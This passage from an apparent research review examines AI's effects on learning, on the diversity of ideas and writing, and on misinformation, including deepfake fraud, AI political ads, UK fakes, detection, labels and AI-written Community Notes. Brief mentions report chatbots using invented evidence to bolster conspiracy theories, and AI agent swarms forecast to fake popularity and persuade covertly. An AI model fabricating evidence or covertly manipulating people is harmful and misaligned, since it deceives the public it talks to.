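This fits the experiments, but the effect is surprisingly large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, or about 0.7 SD on the measure used in studies of single subjects. Even 0.7 SD would be more than three times the 0.19 SD loss in the Turkish trial. Some students may have turned to AI because they had already lost interest in school, in which case their scores would have fallen anyway. Students also reported from memory when they had started using AI, though teachers had asked them to check their accounts' registration dates.

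Surveys that link AI use to weaker critical thinking are harder still to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe much of the earlier evidence on lost skills, including a 2025 study by Gerlich, as largely correlational. If heavy AI users score lower on critical thinking tests, AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. The second explanation is plausible because, in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less and scored lower on fluid intelligence were more likely to accept the AI's answers uncritically. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

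### Whether ideas and writing become more alike

A chatbot tends to give similar suggestions to people who ask the same question. Suppose ten members of Ruth's residents' association ask one how to settle the dispute over the tree, and it tells them all to hire a surveyor. Each member may come to the meeting with a better proposal than they would have thought of alone, but all ten will propose the same thing.

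Several experiments have found that using AI makes different people's ideas and writing more alike. In a study by Doshi and Hauser, described in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), evaluators rated individual stories as more creative when writers used AI-generated ideas, but different writers' stories were also more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT were more similar too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a model trained to follow instructions made argumentative essays less varied.

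Writing style can converge even if the ideas don't. The same paper describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that LLMs made writing more uniform but left its core content intact. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that when an LLM rewrote research abstracts, the writers' native languages became harder to detect. The researchers had every abstract rewritten, so they regard their result as an upper limit on what happens in practice.

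Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI wrote essays no more alike than those of other students, even though a detector classified much more of their text as AI-written. They suggest that open-ended essay questions allow many good answers, while people brainstorming with AI may settle on the same suggestions. Another possible reason is that all the students on a topic had received the same introductory reading. Their essays were already very similar without AI, which left less room for AI to increase the similarity.

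### Shared answers and shared mistakes

Variety also helps a group get facts right, because different people's mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone instead copies an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes. Real people's errors are never fully independent, so the actual loss would be smaller, and there might be none.

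The economic model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, described at the start of the report, adds a longer-term danger that people will stop learning for themselves and so contribute less to shared knowledge. The students in China who had AI do their homework behaved much as that model predicts. The American undergraduates did the opposite, spending a larger share of their time on reading and research when they had AI.

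*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several AI assistants with different roles could expose writers to a wider range of ideas than a single general one, but could also distract them more.

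## AI-generated misinformation and how far it spreads

A chatbot's mistakes mislead people who ask it questions, but people also use AI to make false articles, pictures, recordings and videos and show them to others who didn't ask for them. This content now costs very little to make, but its makers still have to get people to see it, believe it and act on it. The evidence so far suggests that the difficulty of doing this has kept harm from growing as fast as the amount of false content. Two exceptions are fraud aimed at one person, which doesn't need a wide audience, and political campaigns, which can pay to reach people.

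### From production to action

Suppose a dishonest tree-felling firm makes a fake video of a lime tree crushing a house. In Ruth's town 10,000 people see it, 5% of them believe it, and 2% of the believers pay to have a tree cut down. The firm gains

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10 customers.

With AI, the firm can make 100 such videos for the old price of one, but the residents don't have 100 times as many hours to watch them. If total views only double, the firm gets 20 customers. AI would help the firm more by making the video more convincing or showing it to more people.

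The need to attract attention hardly limits deception aimed at a single person. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals used an AI-generated voice to impersonate the chief executive of a German company. The head of its UK subsidiary believed them and transferred $243,000.

### How much content AI produces

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detection software on 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. Detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing, so the team corrected for both errors. They estimated the false alarms from pages collected before 2022, when hardly any contained AI text, and the misses from texts of known origin. After these corrections, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage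 points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Most of the growth in AI text came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. On the least-linked sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most-linked ones. Links are only a rough measure of readership, but AI text has probably grown fastest on sites with small audiences.

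American politicians use AI text and images too. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) draws on websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable use of both AI text and AI images rose over the period, challengers used more AI than incumbents, and campaigns rarely disclosed it. Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections used modestly less AI in federal races, but not measurably less overall. Those laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, so they don't apply to uses such as drafting a candidate's biography with a chatbot.

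Neither study measured how much of this content was false. The 24% includes both invented news stories and ordinary pages, such as a hair salon's website edited with a chatbot.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times what they spent in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This figure doesn't measure misinformation, since an advertisement can count because it used AI-generated footage of a handshake instead of stock footage.

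Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69% of the 164 AI advertisements the group had found by early September did not disclose the use of AI. By 11 October the group had found 220 videos, and more than 70% had no disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The true share without a disclosure is probably higher, because the group found advertisements partly by searching for disclosures.

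Campaigns had spent $137 million on those 220 videos, an average of about $620,000 each. AI can make a video for a tiny fraction of that, but showing it to voters is still expensive.

Some of the advertisements invented events. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, describes six advertisements by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings about "changing the gender of all your offspring" to the tune of "My Favorite Things". It was viewed online millions of times, and the group's AI advertisements together appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times. Both figures may count the same person more than once.

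The musical advertisement could give viewers a false belief about Talarico's position on gender reassignment surgery for minors, which he had said that month he opposed, even though few viewers probably thought he had filmed it. A label saying "made with AI" would not correct that belief. Another advertisement showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had called for a "giant welcome mat" but also for "a lock on the door", which the advertisement left out. His critics had also been cutting the quotation short without using AI.

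### Fakes that circulated in the UK

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a report by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examines 112 items that Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. People had seen these items tens of millions of times in total. The report assesses whether each item was seriously misleading, whether enough people believed it to matter, and whether those people had the means and motive to act on it.

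| Judgment | Items |
|---|---|
| Substantial potential to cause or contribute to harm | 46 |
| Little or no potential, because too few people believed it | 24 |
| Little or no potential, because the topic was unimportant | 19 |
| Little or no potential, because it was only slightly inaccurate | 17 |
| Little or no potential, because believers would not or could not act | 6 |

Politics was the most common subject. Many videos showed politicians announcing invented policies, such as a £750 fine for using the heating after 9pm or a limit of two flights a year. The possible harms ranged from lost money to vigilante violence.

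The team judged that the 46 items could cause harm, not that they had, based partly on what similar claims had led to in the past. Full Fact picks claims that seem worth checking, so the harmless share is probably larger among all AI fakes than in this sample. The original fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases.

Some of the people who make such videos don't care about British politics. The report cites a BBC investigation that traced anti-immigration AI videos to fakers overseas, and suggests that money is one motive, since content about topics in the news earns them income.

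### Influence operations and coordinated accounts

Governments' covert political operations do not always find an audience, even when they use AI. In August 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that was producing articles and social media comments about the US election, among other topics. OpenAI found that most of the social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. But OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product failed, and it can only describe the operations it catches.

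AI does make such operations more productive. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI. It published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. That is evidence of cheaper production without a loss of quality, but it doesn't show that more people read the site. (Operators can also plant false stories for chatbots to repeat, as described earlier.)

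Coordinated AI accounts could help misinformation get attention. A thousand accounts that like and answer one another's posts can make an unpopular view look popular, and a platform that promotes popular posts may then show them to real people. Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that "swarms" of AI agents could do this while adapting to the responses they get, but their article is a forecast. The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView can't show whether such accounts would attract attention elsewhere, because readers there had asked for counterarguments.

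Engagement is also a less useful measure of this kind of operation's influence. Fake accounts can produce likes and replies themselves, and an account that spends months chatting in a small group may influence its members without writing a popular post.

### Telling real from synthetic

People are poor at recognising synthetic content by looking or listening. A meta-analysis of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues (2024) found an average accuracy of about 56%, with a confidence interval that included the 50% expected from guessing.

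Most of the fakes in those studies came from older tools, so people may do worse with current ones. But the tests are harder than everyday life in one way, because participants usually judge a clip by itself. Full Fact's checkers often relied on evidence from elsewhere. In 60 of the 112 UK cases, they noted that no credible source had reported the event. In 63, something conflicted with known facts. For example, a picture of Venezuela's captured president, Nicolás Maduro, showed him in different clothes from those in verified images. Ordinary readers can look for such evidence too, but they have to suspect a fake first.

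Outside the laboratory, people often rely on their politics to judge whether a recording is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined responses to a recording that the news presenter Jonny Gould posted in March 2024. It seemed to show the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians, but investigators found that AI had generated it. In 106 of the most-liked comments, people mostly distrusted the post, mainly because it conflicted with their political views. Some believed the recording and rejected only Gould's account of what it meant. People who doubt a fake for political reasons will probably also doubt a real recording that conflicts with their views.

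### Whether AI-written falsehoods convince more

Early evidence suggests that AI-written propaganda is about as convincing as propaganda written by people. Goldstein and colleagues (2024) had more than 8,000 Americans read either real articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns or articles that GPT-3 wrote on the same themes. Among people who read nothing, 24% agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and 44% of those who read GPT-3's. When a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3's articles were sometimes as convincing as the originals.

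GPT-3 is very old, and a newer model would probably do better. But these are single articles, and readers can't ask follow-up questions. Conversation may be more dangerous, since chatbots have used invented evidence to make conspiracy theories more believable. However, it is harder to keep someone talking to a chatbot than to get them to glance at a post.

### What labels do

Readers may take an "AI-generated" label, which describes how content was made, as a judgment of whether it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Such labels therefore make readers somewhat more doubtful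 of true content without helping them identify false content.

*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) warns that when platforms mark only some synthetic media, users may assume that everything unmarked is trustworthy, which is a serious problem if most fakes carry no mark. Watermarks, which are signals that some AI tools build into their output, helped Full Fact's checkers in only 36 of the 112 UK cases. In 13 of those 36, the watermark was a Google one that people couldn't see and only Google's SynthID system could detect.

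### The liar's dividend

If people know that AI can fake a recording, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says someone cloned his voice. The claim could help his defence even if the judges eventually reject it.

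*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the liar's dividend in terms of probability. Suppose 100 damaging recordings of politicians are in circulation and voters think 5 are fake. Without other evidence, a voter should be 95% sure that any one recording is real. If voters come to think that 40 are fake, that confidence should drop to 60%, and a politician's denial becomes more believable even though the recordings haven't changed.

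Cameras could add a digital signature that forgers can't copy. Suppose 60 of the 100 recordings are real and 54 of those have a signature. Politicians can no longer plausibly deny those 54. But the unsigned recordings now consist of 6 real ones and 40 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned recording is real is only

6 / (6 + 40) ≈ 13%.

A witness who filmed a crime on an old phone would be easier to dismiss than before.

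The main experimental evidence comes from Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, who ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read a response in which the politician apologised, said nothing or falsely called the story misinformation. The false claim won politicians more support than an apology or silence did, including among supporters of the other party. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective when participants saw the scandal on video.

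Those experiments took place before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence. People may have rejected the denials because they still thought video was hard to fake. If so, falsely calling a real video fake probably works better now. The false claims did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, so one politician's lie seems to do limited damage beyond the story it is about.

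### Were the fears overblown?

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, and gave three reasons. First, more misinformation would have little effect because there was already more of it than people wanted, and a small group who sought it out consumed most of it. Second, better fakes would add little because propagandists could already edit photographs or put false captions on real ones. Third, personalised messages would work only slightly better than general ones and would still have to reach their targets.

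The 2024 US election fitted this argument, as AI did not play an outsized role in that year's misinformation. People trying to deceive voters still relied mainly on older methods such as misrepresented images. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) describes how a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice reached New Hampshire voters in January, and how American regulators banned AI voices in such calls within days. The large persuasion experiments also support the point about personalisation, since information about the listener made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

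The argument about supply and demand works best for obscure producers who depend on people seeking out their content. It fits 2026 less well, because much of that year's AI-made political content came from campaigns and allied groups that could pay to show it to voters. Tuquero reports that campaigns had avoided generative AI in 2024 partly because they feared a backlash, and that this reluctance was fading. Falling production costs don't by themselves explain why respectable organisations became more willing to use it. Nobody has yet shown that the advertisements changed many votes, so the prediction of small effects on elections may still be right.

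Simon, Altay and Mercier also wrote before experiments had shown how persuasive chatbots can be in conversation. They will need to revise their argument if coordinated accounts become able to start such conversations with strangers and keep them going. Their argument also gives little reassurance about fraud, because a fraudster with a convincing voice has to fool only one person.

### AI-written fact-checking notes

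AI also makes corrections easier to write, and these have to compete for attention too. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes with sources to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The programme has allowed AI writers since September 2025, but human ratings still determine which notes appear publicly.

A note needs support from raters who usually disagree. In simplified form, the software explains each rating as

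rating ≈ *h* + *v* × *s*,

where *v* is the rater's viewpoint, *s* is how strongly the note appeals to one side, and *h* is its helpfulness once that appeal has been taken out. Let left-leaning raters have *v* = −1 and right-leaning ones *v* = +1. A note that scores 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right has *h* = 0.5 and *s* = −0.4. A note that scores 0.7 from both sides has *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 0, so it ranks higher. If nine raters in ten were on the left, a simple average would instead favour the partisan note, by 0.82 to 0.7.

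Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI system for writing fact-checking notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 volunteers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human ones among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters also considered the AI's notes less biased and better sourced.

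Even so, only 13% of the AI's notes were shown publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often arrived late and collected fewer ratings. The AI's notes did slightly better than people's among volunteers who had rated every note on a post.

By June 2026 AI writers had become faster. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their AI wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed that month. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the AI's note came first 60% of the time. The AI needed only 22% of all the ratings, which saves volunteers' time, because it withheld or deleted notes it predicted would fail.

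Notes need to appear quickly because they can't help people who have already seen the post. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But even in the largest feed open to AI writers, the typical post was about three hours old when it entered the feed.

People still cover much that AI misses. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. People did well on fast-moving subjects. Volunteers rate how helpful notes are, and a note can seem fair to both sides and still be wrong. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because there is often no authoritative source on a newly made picture.
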